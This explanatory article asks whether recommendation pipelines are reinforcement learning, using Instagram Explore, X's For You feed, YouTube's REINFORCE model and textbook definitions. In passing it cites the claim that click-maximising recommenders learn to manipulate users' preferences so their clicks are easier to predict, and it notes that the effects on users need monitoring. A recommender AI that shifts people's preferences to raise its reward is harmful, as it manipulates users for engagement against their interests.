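# Is a recommendation pipeline reinforcement learning? Classifying the components and the whole system

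## How a recommendation pipeline works and what the learning labels mean

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue, such as videos, posts, products, news stories or advertisements, to show a particular person at a given moment. Recommender systems choose what appears on YouTube's home page, in Amazon's product suggestions and in Instagram and TikTok feeds. On a large platform, the system consists of many models and rules that run one after another, which engineers call a pipeline, a funnel or a cascade.

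Most of the models in a recommendation pipeline learn from records of what users did. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict answers from examples whose answers are known. In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. People disagree about which term fits a recommendation pipeline, partly because they often consider different things, some a single model and others the system formed by the models and their users.

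### From catalogue to screen

When a person opens Explore, Instagram's discovery page, the recommendation pipeline selects from billions of photos and videos. The person will look at a few dozen at most and expects them to appear immediately. Instagram's owner, Meta, has described the pipeline in an engineering post, *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), and on a public information page, *Instagram Explore AI system*, which it last updated in June 2026.

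The first stage is candidate generation, which many companies call retrieval. Several generators run in parallel. Some follow simple rules, such as fetching trending posts. Others look for items similar to those the person recently liked or saved. Together they fetch up to 1,500 items, according to Meta's 2026 page, so roughly one item in a million, or fewer, reaches the next stage.

The two-tower network is an important type of candidate generator. One neural network turns data about the user into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate network does the same for each item. Training moves a user's embedding close to the embeddings of items that the user engaged with. Because the item network uses no information about the user, Meta can run it over the catalogue ahead of time, once a day, and store the results. When a request arrives, the system computes only the user's embedding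 and finds the stored items nearest to it. Processing users and items separately makes this fast, but it also means the networks cannot use features that describe a user and an item together, such as how long the user has spent on the author's posts. Meta's engineers note that such features are usually the most powerful.

Pipelines have stages because of this trade of accuracy for speed. Suppose an accurate ranker needed only ten microseconds per item. On a single processor, it would take close to three hours to score a billion items, but a thousandth of a second to score a hundred. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from the e-commerce recommendation team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, gives the time limit for a large recommender as a few hundred milliseconds. So faster, less accurate models remove most of the items, and slower, more accurate models score the rest.

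Ranking on Explore takes two steps. A light ranker, again a two-tower network, cuts the 1,500 candidates to 100. In the 2023 version, Meta trained the light ranker to predict which items the heavy ranker would place near the top, so its training examples came from another model's output and only indirectly from users. The heavy ranker then estimates, for each of the 100 items, how likely the person is to take various actions. Meta's 2026 page lists several dozen of these predictions, including following the author, commenting, watching more than 95% of a video and tapping "Not Interested".

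To rank posts, the system combines the model's predicted probabilities into a score for each one. Meta's 2023 post describes a formula, called the value model, that multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a request to see less of something −20. A post with a 30% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of such a request scores 0.20. A post with a 20% chance of a click, a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of such a request scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would click on it. The company sets the weights and tunes them by watching how the platform's overall engagement figures respond.

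If the pipeline always showed the items with the highest scores, it would gather no evidence about the rest. A new post with a low estimate would get no views, and without views its estimate could not improve. Many companies therefore add exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them. *PinDCO* (2026) describes a simple method that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses to choose among versions of an advertisement. Most of the time the system shows the version with the highest score, but with a small probability, written ε (epsilon), it picks one of the others at random. With ε at 5% and eleven versions, each of the ten lower-scoring ones gets half a percent of the views. This method is called epsilon-greedy, and Pinterest uses the reactions it collects this way to label new training data. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinEqualizer* how Pinterest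 explores at several stages: when choosing which new posts enter the searchable catalogue, when generating candidates and when ranking them. It does so because a new post dropped at one stage cannot benefit from exploration at the next.

After scoring, the pipeline applies re-ranking rules that engineers write by hand. On Explore, these rules remove or lower items that other checks have flagged as possibly harmful, and they break up runs of posts by the same author. The person then sees the resulting list.

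Then the system records what happened. *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026) reports that Toutiao, a Chinese news app, logs the features of the user, the items and the context for every request, along with the full list of candidates. User reactions exist only for impressions, the much smaller set of items that the system showed to someone. The company trains the next version of its models on these records. Meta's engineers wrote in 2023 that they could fine-tune Explore's rankers every hour, as soon as new data came in. The new version then handles the next requests. This cycle, in which the system's choices shape the data its next version learns from, is called the closed loop.

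The split between candidate generation and ranking is older than any of these systems. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) described YouTube's recommender as two neural networks, one for each stage. They called this split the classic two-stage dichotomy of information retrieval, the field that also produced search engines. They added deep learning to both stages and credited it with dramatic gains in performance.

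Ten years later, the sequence on Explore still roughly describes most feeds, though there is usually one more cut in the middle. In the normal pattern that *OneTrans-V2* describes, a first stage selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of about a billion, a second narrows them to hundreds, and a third puts these in order. Toutiao's numbers are similar. The stages are no longer always separate models. ByteDance now runs all three as tasks of a single neural network, while keeping the successive cuts, and reports that the new system handles 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware. OneRec goes further and replaces the stages with one generative model that produces the recommendations, with a ranker supplying the reward in training.

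### The labels, applied to the same feed

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard textbook definitions. It describes supervised learning as learning from labelled examples that a knowledgeable outside supervisor provides. Each example pairs a situation with the right response to it, and the aim is to respond correctly to situations that were not among the examples. For instance, people mark messages as spam or not spam, and a spam filter learns from these labels to sort messages that nobody has marked.

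Explore's heavy ranker learns in much the same way. Its examples are past impressions, and its labels are logged outcomes, such as whether the user liked the post or scrolled past it. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted probabilities match these outcomes as closely as possible, and doesn't involve choosing what to show.

A spam filter's training label gives the right answer for an email, but a label in the feed's log gives only the outcome of showing one item. It doesn't show whether another item would have done better. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) calls the setting supervised when a dataset reveals the reward of every item in every situation, and bandit when it reveals only the chosen item's reward. By that standard a feed's log is bandit data, even where the company fits its ranker to the log with an ordinary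 supervised method.

A policy is the rule, fixed or random, that maps a situation to the item shown. A reward is a number, received after a choice, that measures how good the immediate result was. On Explore, the situation is all the information the system has when the request comes in. A natural reward is the value model's sum, calculated from the person's real reactions instead of the predicted ones.

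Companies would presumably prefer to reward the long-term outcomes they care about, such as whether people are satisfied and keep coming back, but they mostly reward engagement instead. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses that word for any score built from moment-to-moment actions such as clicks and likes. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, he explains that engagement serves as a stand-in because there is no good way to connect a decision about one post with its effect months later, whereas a click or a like gives feedback on every post.

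No single stage of the pipeline determines what the person sees. The candidate generators limit what the ranker can choose from, exploration overrides some of the ranker's choices, and the re-ranking rules change the order again. The pipeline policy is the combined rule that takes a request and produces the displayed items. Hron and colleagues likewise treat a recommender as a map from situations to probabilities over items. They simulated two-stage recommenders on artificial data and on Amazon product reviews, and separated the losses that occurred because the best item never reached the ranker from those that occurred because the ranker passed over the best item it had. The combined systems did much better than their candidate generators would have done alone. The researchers also proved that candidate generators trained independently of one another can leave the whole system no better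 than random choice. These results concern the quality of recommendations and do not settle what to call the system, but they give a reason to name the joint rule separately, because one cannot infer a pipeline's behaviour from its parts taken separately.

A contextual bandit is a learner that picks an action for each situation, sees only that action's reward, and assumes that the action does not change later situations. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler learns what each machine pays only by playing it. In the feed, a contextual bandit might choose the post at the top of the page. It would look at the user's history and the time of day, show one post, record whether the user liked it, and adjust its estimates. It would also have to explore, because it sees no reward for posts it doesn't show. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports on a contextual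 bandit that selects and orders the top seven blocks of recommendations on a shopping page. Yan's *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* (2021) describes how Netflix used one to choose which picture to show each member to advertise a film. The reward was the minutes of viewing that followed.

A contextual bandit treats each visit as if it came from a new person, so it ignores how a recommendation affects that person's later visits. Reinforcement learning in the full sense drops this assumption. Sutton and Barto define it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward, and they give it two distinguishing features. The learner discovers by trial and error which actions yield reward, and an action may affect the next situation and therefore all later rewards. They treat contextual bandits as an intermediate case, which involves trial and error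 but no delayed effects. Even within one textbook, then, the term "reinforcement learning" has a narrower and a wider use.

The quantity that a reinforcement learner tries to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return, which adds up the rewards that follow a choice at time *t*:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward right after the choice, Rₜ₊₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps later is worth 81%. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call a learner with this setting myopic.

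An invented example shows how γ affects a feed. Suppose the feed can open with a shocking clip or a cooking lesson. The clip earns a reward of 1, but the user then closes the app. The lesson earns only 0.6, but the user stays for two more items that earn 0.6 each. A myopic learner chooses the clip. With γ at 0.9, the lesson is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63, so the learner chooses the lesson. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.46. A longer view isn't necessarily kinder to the user, although this example makes it look that way. Counting later rewards favors any effect on the user that raises them, whether or not the user would welcome it.

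Sutton and Barto describe a comparison of the two aims by a team at Adobe, led by Georgios Theocharous. The team used data from two banks whose websites had shown customers one of several offers. One dataset held about 200,000 interactions with seven possible offers, and the other held four million with twelve. The first policy mostly chose the offer that a trained model predicted was most likely to get an immediate click. The second used a reinforcement learning method to maximize clicks over a customer's repeated visits. The team estimated from logged data, without trying the policies on live customers, that the first policy would get more clicks per visit and the second more clicks per visitor.

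Both policies in that study used the same supervised algorithm, a random forest, for fitting. One of them was reinforcement learning because of the quantity the team trained the algorithm to estimate, so knowing the type of model inside a system doesn't help much in choosing its label. The team called its click-predicting policy "greedy", as many writers do when a policy ignores later rewards, but that policy did explore, by showing other offers a small part of the time. Since a feed can ignore later rewards and still explore, or the reverse, it is clearer to call a policy greedy when it always shows the item with the highest current estimate, and myopic when it gives no weight to later rewards.

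Yan observed in 2021 that most recommenders learn from historical data, retrain at intervals, aim at the immediate click or purchase and tend to neglect new items. The typical ranker is therefore trained like a spam filter, but most feeds have probably also influenced their own later training data. A spam filter's verdict on today's mail has little direct influence on which messages people send tomorrow, although spammers do adapt to filters. A ranker's scores, however, decide which posts get impressions, and posts without impressions produce no reactions to learn from. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named this a direct feedback loop in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), meaning that a model influences the selection of its own future training data.

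Engineers train a click predictor as they would train a spam filter, but its output then determines which data its next version learns from. The pipeline could therefore be classified as supervised learning, as reinforcement learning, or as supervised learning in each part and reinforcement learning as a whole. People dispute the label because accusations of manipulation rely on it, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that click-maximising algorithms learn to change users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. The label also matters for judging reinforcement learning's safety record, which looks very different if it includes feeds that billions of people have used for years.

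## Criteria for calling something reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement learning" for a problem, for "a class of solution methods" suited to that problem, and for the research field that studies both. They add that failing to separate the problem from the methods causes many confusions. The two are easy to confuse in recommendation pipelines, because a company can face a reinforcement learning problem without using any reinforcement learning methods.

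### The problem and the methods

The reinforcement learning problem is to gain reward by acting in an environment that one's actions affect. Researchers usually describe it as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a reward at each step, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The learner does not know these probabilities in advance. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In a feed, the state might be a person's viewing history, the action might be the item shown, and the next state would be their history at the next request.

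Q-learning and policy gradients are the best-known methods. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets the size of the correction, and "max" picks the action a′ with the highest estimate in the next state. If γ is 0, the term for the next state disappears, and the rule moves the estimate towards r. An ordinary click predictor does much the same when it fits its estimates to logged clicks. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy itself. It samples an action from the policy's current probabilities, observes the reward, and makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

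Sutton and Barto define a reinforcement learning method as "any effective way of solving reinforcement learning problems". *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise calls reinforcement learning a family of approaches to decision problems written as Markov decision processes. Taken literally, these definitions include dynamic programming, which calculates the best policy from full knowledge of the probabilities, without trial and error. Sutton and Barto accept this, though they admit it feels "a little unnatural". Many people use the term more narrowly, for Q-learning, policy gradients and related methods.

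A walking robot faces a reinforcement learning problem, since each step determines the position from which it must take the next. Yet Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the engineers at Boston Dynamics had achieved their legged robots' abilities through careful modelling and design, without learning them from data. Systems that do learn can also do without the typical reinforcement learning methods. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021) compared contextual bandit algorithms that decide what to try and use standard supervised learning routines to learn from the results.

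A program can also use a reinforcement learning method on a problem where its actions don't affect later situations. The tutorial *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* applies policy gradients to general optimisation problems, such as finding the lowest point of a function. The program draws candidate solutions from a probability distribution, rewards the good ones, and shifts the distribution towards them. The tutorial calls this a "stateless RL problem" because no candidate changes the situation in which the program tries the next one. So a company's report that it trained a ranker with policy gradients doesn't establish whether the ranker takes account of a recommendation's later effects.

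### Five criteria

Most arguments about whether to call a system reinforcement learning concern five properties: whether the learner gets feedback only on the action it chose, whether its actions change later situations, whether its objective counts later reward, whether it explores deliberately, and whether it updates automatically from the results.

Sutton and Barto treat the type of feedback as the most important difference between reinforcement learning and other kinds of learning. A shop that shows each customer one of five banners gets feedback only on the banner it chose, because the customer's response doesn't reveal how the other four would have done. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can score every possible forecast once the thermometer reads 18 degrees. For a feed, the type of feedback depends on what counts as the action. If the action is showing an item, the log contains feedback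 only on the items people saw. If the action is the ranker's predicted probability of a click, a recorded click is enough to score every probability the ranker could have given, so the same log is ordinary supervised data.

Reading the code can't fully settle whether actions change later situations, because that depends on the world outside the code. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a Markov decision process with an arrow from the action to the next state. That arrow is what distinguishes it from the paper's diagram of a contextual bandit. HeartSteps, a phone app that decides when to suggest a walk, has this arrow because it deals with the same person many times, and poorly delivered prompts can drive people to delete such an app. A clinical trial that assigns each new patient to one of two treatments normally lacks the arrow,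 because one patient's treatment does not affect who arrives next. A feed has the arrow if what people see today affects what they do tomorrow, even if its designers assumed otherwise.

An example with two items shows what it means for an objective to count later reward. Suppose a feed can open the first of ten sessions with item P or item Q. The user clicks on P with probability 0.30, and the chance of a click stays at 0.30 in each of the next nine sessions. The user clicks on Q with probability only 0.25, but seeing Q raises the chance of a click to 0.40 in each of the next nine sessions. The expected clicks are:

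P: 0.30 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.0

Q: 0.25 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.85

A myopic learner picks P because its click rate of 0.30 is higher than Q's 0.25. A learner that adds up clicks over all ten sessions picks Q. More data would not change the myopic learner's choice, because even if it showed Q, it would correctly record a click rate of 0.25 for Q and attribute the extra clicks in later sessions to whichever items it showed then.

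Gazi and colleagues explain the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. This gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and one step when γ is 0. In the example, a γ slightly above one third is enough to make Q the better choice. Designers with little data sometimes choose a smaller γ because estimates of long-run reward are noisier.

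A learner explores deliberately when it picks an action partly to learn more about it. Pinterest's epsilon-greedy method does this by choosing some actions at random. Other methods add a bonus to actions whose estimates are uncertain, so a little-known item can be chosen over one with a slightly higher estimate. A search engine that always lists pages in order of estimated relevance does not explore deliberately, even if its estimates change the order every day, though the changes may still produce useful data as a side effect.

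Automatic updating means that the results of past actions change the policy without a person rewriting it. An advertising system that re-estimates click rates every hour and acts on the new estimates has this property. A program that defeated champion human players of Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game, had it only during training. Gazi and colleagues recount that its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it as a fixed controller that no longer learned. It remains a standard example of reinforcement learning, so people evidently apply the label based on how a system learned, even after the learning has stopped. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task and neglecting learning as adaptation. Research on continual reinforcement learning, where the best learners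 never stop adapting, treats learning as adaptation.

### Thermostats and three kinds of feedback

A thermostat reads the temperature and switches a furnace on or off, which affects the next reading. It acts in an environment that it changes, but few people would call it reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues use the thermostat example to separate hand-designed control from learned control in a scheme with three kinds of feedback.

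Gilbert and colleagues call the loop between a policy and its environment control feedback. A thermostat has it, and so does cruise control, which adjusts a car's acceleration according to its measured speed. Their examples also include a doctor who follows a dosing schedule, changing the dose as the patient progresses. In all of these, the actions change while the rule that produces them stays the same. Gilbert and colleagues say that such systems are usually not called reinforcement learning because experts, such as control engineers or doctors, set the rule's parameters, whereas in reinforcement learning an algorithm sets them.

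In behavioural feedback, a system changes its decision rule through trial and error. A smart thermostat could measure how steady it has kept a room and then change how quickly it turns on the furnace. Its designers must decide how it will measure its success and correct itself, whereas designers of an ordinary thermostat must decide at what temperature the furnace comes on. Control engineers also test their designs against some measure of performance, but reinforcement learning makes the testing systematic and automatic.

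Exogenous feedback runs through parts of the world that the system's task description leaves out. If many homes install smart thermostats, the temperature people find comfortable may shift, and so may the load on the electricity network. If a video recommender rewards attention, creators may turn to outrage and conspiracy theories. In both cases the policy changes its environment, but its designers did not include that change among the things it could learn about.

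The scheme counts a system as reinforcement learning only if its parameters are set automatically, which is a narrower test than Sutton and Barto's. They count all work on optimal control as, in a sense, work on reinforcement learning, so a thermostat rule an engineer derived by dynamic programming would meet their definition but not the scheme's. Feeds meet the narrower test only in part. An algorithm sets a ranker's parameters, but on Explore, people choose the weights that turn its predictions into a score. Gilbert and colleagues found that many applications of the time worked this way, using hand-designed policies to act on predictions from occasionally updated models. They also warn that behavioural and exogenous feedback can appear in supervised systems if a company retrains its models on fresh data. Their scheme is therefore more useful for describing which loops a deployed system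 contains than for sorting systems into two groups.

### Click predictors, greedy bandits and old logs

The table applies the five criteria to the thermostat and to some other systems near the boundary.

| System | Feedback scores only the chosen action | Actions change later situations | Objective counts later reward | Explores deliberately | Updates automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No reward at all | Yes | No | No | No |
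| Click predictor trained once | Yes, if the action is the item | Yes, if users react over time | No | No | No |
| Greedy bandit | Yes | Assumes not | No | No | Yes |
| Exploring bandit | Yes | Assumes not | Only through what it learns | Yes | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A company might train a click predictor on last year's log, which came from an earlier system's choices, then use it to rank items and never retrain it. Users' reactions to the rankings would never affect the predictor. Few people would call this reinforcement learning, but it fits the very broad definition in *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, which requires little more than that the learning algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards. Under that definition, supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning. The essay adds that supervised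 learning is simpler mainly because the data do not depend on the algorithm's behaviour. This is true of a predictor trained once, but not when the company trains the next version on reactions to the current one's choices.

A greedy bandit updates its estimates after every reward and always picks the action with the highest one. It does not meet the definition of reinforcement learning in Gilbert and colleagues' glossary, which refers to "exploring and taking actions sequentially", because it does not explore. Sutton and Barto treat it as a poor solution to a genuine bandit problem. On 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, the greedy method found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, the best action gave disappointing results at first and the method never returned to it. A method that explored 10% of the time usually found the best action, though its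 random choices kept it from picking that action more than 91% of the time. These results suggest that a good learner needs to explore, but they give less reason to make exploration part of the definition, since a learner that does badly at a task is still attempting it.

Offline reinforcement learning derives a policy from a fixed set of old records, without trying anything new, and it can still aim at reward over many steps. Adobe used logged data to learn its long-term policy for bank customers. Gilbert and colleagues describe the offline approach as reinforcement learning with the behavioural feedback removed, which makes it safer to develop because the learner makes no mistakes on live users. However, the learner can't test its estimates, and the policy may go out of date as conditions change. Some systems fall between offline learning and constant updating. They collect data for a while,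 learn as much as they can from it, and then release a new policy.

If offline reinforcement learning counts as reinforcement learning, then neither exploration nor automatic updating after deployment is necessary. Nearly everything called reinforcement learning uses feedback only on the chosen action, but a click log also contains this kind of feedback, so having it isn't sufficient.

### Whether bandits count

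Bandits are designed to meet only some of the criteria, and experts disagree about whether they count as reinforcement learning. Many people who build or teach bandits say they do. *Contextual Bandits*, from the documentation of the open-source machine learning library Vowpal Wabbit, describes a "contextual bandits approach to reinforcement learning". In a podcast, Microsoft Research (2019) presented Personalizer, the company's contextual bandit service, as "real world reinforcement learning". In the same episode, John Langford, a co-author of the bandit comparison, discussed moving the field from Markov decision processes towards contextual bandits. Janson and Kakade (2023), in *Contextual Bandits & a Real-world RL Case Study*, taught bandits in an introductory course on reinforcement learning, while stating that each context is independent of any previous data.

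Bandits can also be counted as reinforcement learning on mathematical grounds. *Practical Bandits* (2023) describes them as reinforcement learning with a single state, which fits a plain slot machine because it looks the same at every pull. A contextual bandit faces many different situations, so Gazi and colleagues define it instead as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one step. The value of a policy π in situation s is then just the expected immediate reward, V(s) = E[R | S = s]. On this view, the essential criteria are feedback on the chosen action only, exploration, and updating from results. A bandit learner gives up some reward now to explore and improve its future choices, but never to put the user into a more rewarding state, as choosing Q over P does.

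However, the special-case argument also applies to supervised learning. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) show that supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward and a horizon of one. *Clarifying RL* observes that acting, learning and repeating describes any machine learning system that a company keeps updating, including news feeds. *Three seasons of RL* distinguishes reinforcement learning as a metaphor, a tool and a framework, and concludes that all deployed machine learning is reinforcement learning on the framework view. A broad framework can help people notice feedback loops, but if it applies to everything, it can't distinguish one recommender from another. To include bandits but exclude spam filters, a definition must also refer to partial feedback or exploration.

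Stricter definitions require that actions change later situations and that the learner takes account of this. Sutton and Barto use the term "full reinforcement learning problem" to exclude bandits. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) use a similar standard in *RL in Name Only?* to criticize a common way of training language models. A model writes an answer to a question, a checker marks it right or wrong, and an algorithm called GRPO makes the right answers more likely. Developers describe this as a Markov decision process in which each token (a word or part of one) is an action and the text so far is the state.

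Samineni and colleagues object that each new state is only the old text plus one token. The reward arrives at the end, and training divides it equally among all the tokens, whether or not they helped. Nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete, so writing an answer amounts to choosing one arm of a contextual bandit with an enormous number of arms. Under these assumptions, they derive that GRPO reduces to a form of supervised training on the model's own answers after a checker has sorted them. The supervised version did about as well as GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They still credit GRPO with useful exploration because the model learns from its own answers, which would be enough to call it reinforcement learning by the looser standard.

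Under the stricter standard, whether a recommender counts as reinforcement learning can depend on whether one is describing its users or its code. Gazi and colleagues complain that environments and algorithms share names "quite confusingly", and "contextual bandit" is one such name. A company can run a contextual bandit algorithm on people who return every day and whose habits change with what they see. The company then faces the full reinforcement learning problem but uses a method that ignores part of it.

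When assessing claims about manipulation, knowing what a method lacks is more useful than knowing whether it is called reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues argue that contextual bandit algorithms are not optimised to manipulate people, because they cannot plan changes in their users. Users may still change, and because the algorithm does not account for this, someone has to monitor the effects.

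## Labelling each component by how it was trained

On the component view, a learning label describes how a model got its parameters, so it applies to one model at a time. If engineers fitted a model to recorded answers, it is supervised. If they trained it to choose actions that bring more reward, it is a reinforcement learner if the training counted an action's effect on later rewards, and a bandit if it didn't. If someone set the parameters by hand, no learning label applies.

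A company could use the same click predictor to fill in a monthly report for advertisers or to decide what a hundred million people see. The predictor would be labelled "supervised learning" in both cases, because its training was the same. People already label the Gran Turismo program by how it was trained, even though the controller that raced was fixed.

Labelling a pipeline this way requires knowing how the company trained each part. Few companies publish that information, but X (formerly Twitter) published a good deal of it in 2026.

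### X's For You feed

For You mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published code for the feed on January 20, 2026, and large updates on May 15 and August 13. The January version mainly showed how the parts fit together. xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation for the feed's main model, described its contents as "example code". *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, used hypothetical weights to illustrate the scoring.

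The May update added a small trained model that outsiders could run, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) described each stage. The August update added the weights that X uses in production. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that the August update also included the code X uses to train and serve the production model, and synthetic data for outsiders to experiment with.

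According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X still hasn't released the production model's trained parameters, the retrieval indexes, the live retrieval server, the advertising auction or the method for assembling a user's history. Outsiders can study how X trains its models, but without these parts they can't reproduce its predictions for a particular person.

The table gives a component label to each main part of the August version.

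| Part of the feed | Source of its parameters | Component label |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder (posts from followed accounts) | Engineers' rules | No learning |
| SimClusters (posts from strangers) | Patterns in who follows whom | Unsupervised learning |
| Phoenix retrieval (posts from strangers) | Past engagement, most likely | Supervised learning |
| Phoenix ranker | Logged user actions | Supervised learning |
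| Weighted sum of predictions | Configuration file | No learning |
| Author-diversity and out-of-network multipliers | Configuration file | No learning |
| Lift for low-exposure posts | Configuration file | No learning |
| Bandit mode of the lift, off by default | Estimated like rates of new posts | Bandit |

Retrieval gathers a few thousand candidates. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and looks up those from accounts the person follows. Phoenix uses a two-tower network, like the one at Instagram, to find posts from accounts they don't follow. SimClusters, which dates from the Twitter years, groups accounts into communities by who follows whom. This is unsupervised learning, because it finds the groups without labelled answers.

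*xAI* (Bessi, 2026), a close reading of the May code, found that X trains the retrieval model and the ranker independently, each with its own embedding table. They therefore need separate labels. Calling the retrieval model supervised is partly an inference from its two-tower design, which companies normally train on past engagement. The evidence for the ranker is more direct, because Bessi describes it as trained on user actions.

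The ranker's connection with Grok, xAI's language model, has caused some confusion. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an article from a German media research institute, doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in the feed was unclear. The ranker borrows its transformer design from Grok-1, an older language model, but does a different job. According to Bessi, it has no information about a post's subject. It receives a record of what the user engaged with, plus numerical codes for the user, the posts and their authors, and estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. In January it produced 18 such probabilities and a predicted viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions.

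The ranker scores many candidates at once, but its designers kept the candidates from affecting one another's scores. Each prediction is about one person and one post, much as a spam filter classifies one message at a time. The ranker doesn't estimate how showing the post would change the person's behaviour next week. Its prediction of whether the person will follow the post's author comes closest, because following someone changes what the feed offers afterwards. But the ranker predicts only whether the follow will happen, and a person at X decides how much it is worth.

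That value is 4 in the August configuration, against 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Unwelcome reactions have large negative weights, such as −43.2 for "Not interested" and −234 for a report. The system combines the predictions in the same way as Instagram's value model. Suppose the ranker gives a post a 4% chance of a like, a 0.6% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of a copied link and a 0.05% chance of "Not interested". Its score is:

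0.04 × 0.5 + 0.006 × 5 + 0.001 × 20 − 0.0005 × 43.2 = 0.0484

The weights apply to the predicted chances that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to actual likes and reports. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. After the August release, some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this. A real report can affect the ranking only by changing later predictions or through separate systems such as moderation. The sum therefore doesn't learn from users, and its weights change only when someone at X edits them, which has happened several times since August.

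Next, the system multiplies the score by hand-set factors. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score and the later ones lose part of theirs. With the published settings, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, the multiplier for a post that follows *k* others by the same author is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

This gives 62.5% for the second post, 43.75% for the third and about 34% for the fourth. Posts by accounts the person doesn't follow are also multiplied by 0.75. If the post in the example is the second in the list from an account the person doesn't follow, its score falls from 0.0484 to about 0.0227. Three numbers from the configuration (the decay, the floor and the out-of-network factor) have therefore cut the score by more than half. Another step, which X calls VMRanker, then rearranges high-scoring posts so that neighbouring ones are less alike. Its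 formula balances score against similarity, and a single hand-set number, 0.65, controls the balance.

xAI wrote in May that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. The newsletter helloai, in *x just open sourced its algorithm*, described the code as "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it". The claim about features concerns the ranker's inputs, which it learns from directly instead of receiving hundreds of hand-designed statistics. Its outputs, however, still pass through dozens of numbers that people chose. By counting parameters, one would call nearly the whole feed supervised learning. But the order of posts on the screen also depends on a layer that no algorithm trained.

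The lift for low-exposure posts belongs to this layer. In August it applied to posts less than a day old with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. For each request, the system could raise the score of one such post enough to place it about 15th or 16th. This gives new posts some impressions that the ranker alone might not have given them. The lift is a rule with fixed thresholds, though whether it amounts to real exploration depends partly on what X does with the resulting data.

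The code also contained another mode for choosing which post to lift, but it was off by default in August. In this mode, a multi-armed bandit keeps a range of plausible like rates for each eligible post, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the post with the highest draw. This method is usually called Thompson sampling. For a post with 20 likes from 100 views, the drawn rate will nearly always be close to 20%. A post with one like from five views has the same average, but its drawn rate might be 5% or 50%, so the bandit often picks it, and each pick provides more data about its like rate.

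This mode explores deliberately and learns from the results of its own choices, but it doesn't account for how a post affects the user's later visits. It would count as reinforcement learning in the wider sense that includes bandits, but not in the stricter sense. The August version contained code for one component that fits the wider definition, but its default settings left it out of the feed.

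X has since changed how the lift works. By early December 2026, early likes determined which new post got the lift, and the limit on the author's followers had risen to 50,000, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted account of the newest code. Mick does not say whether the bandit chooses the post, though it was built to learn from early likes.

### YouTube's REINFORCE candidate generator

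The best-known example of reinforcement learning in one stage comes from YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a model that chose videos from a catalogue of millions. Google trained it with REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method. The state was the user's history, the action was a video, and the model gave every video a probability. The reward included the user's viewing over the following hours, with later viewing discounted, so the training met even the stricter standard for reinforcement learning.

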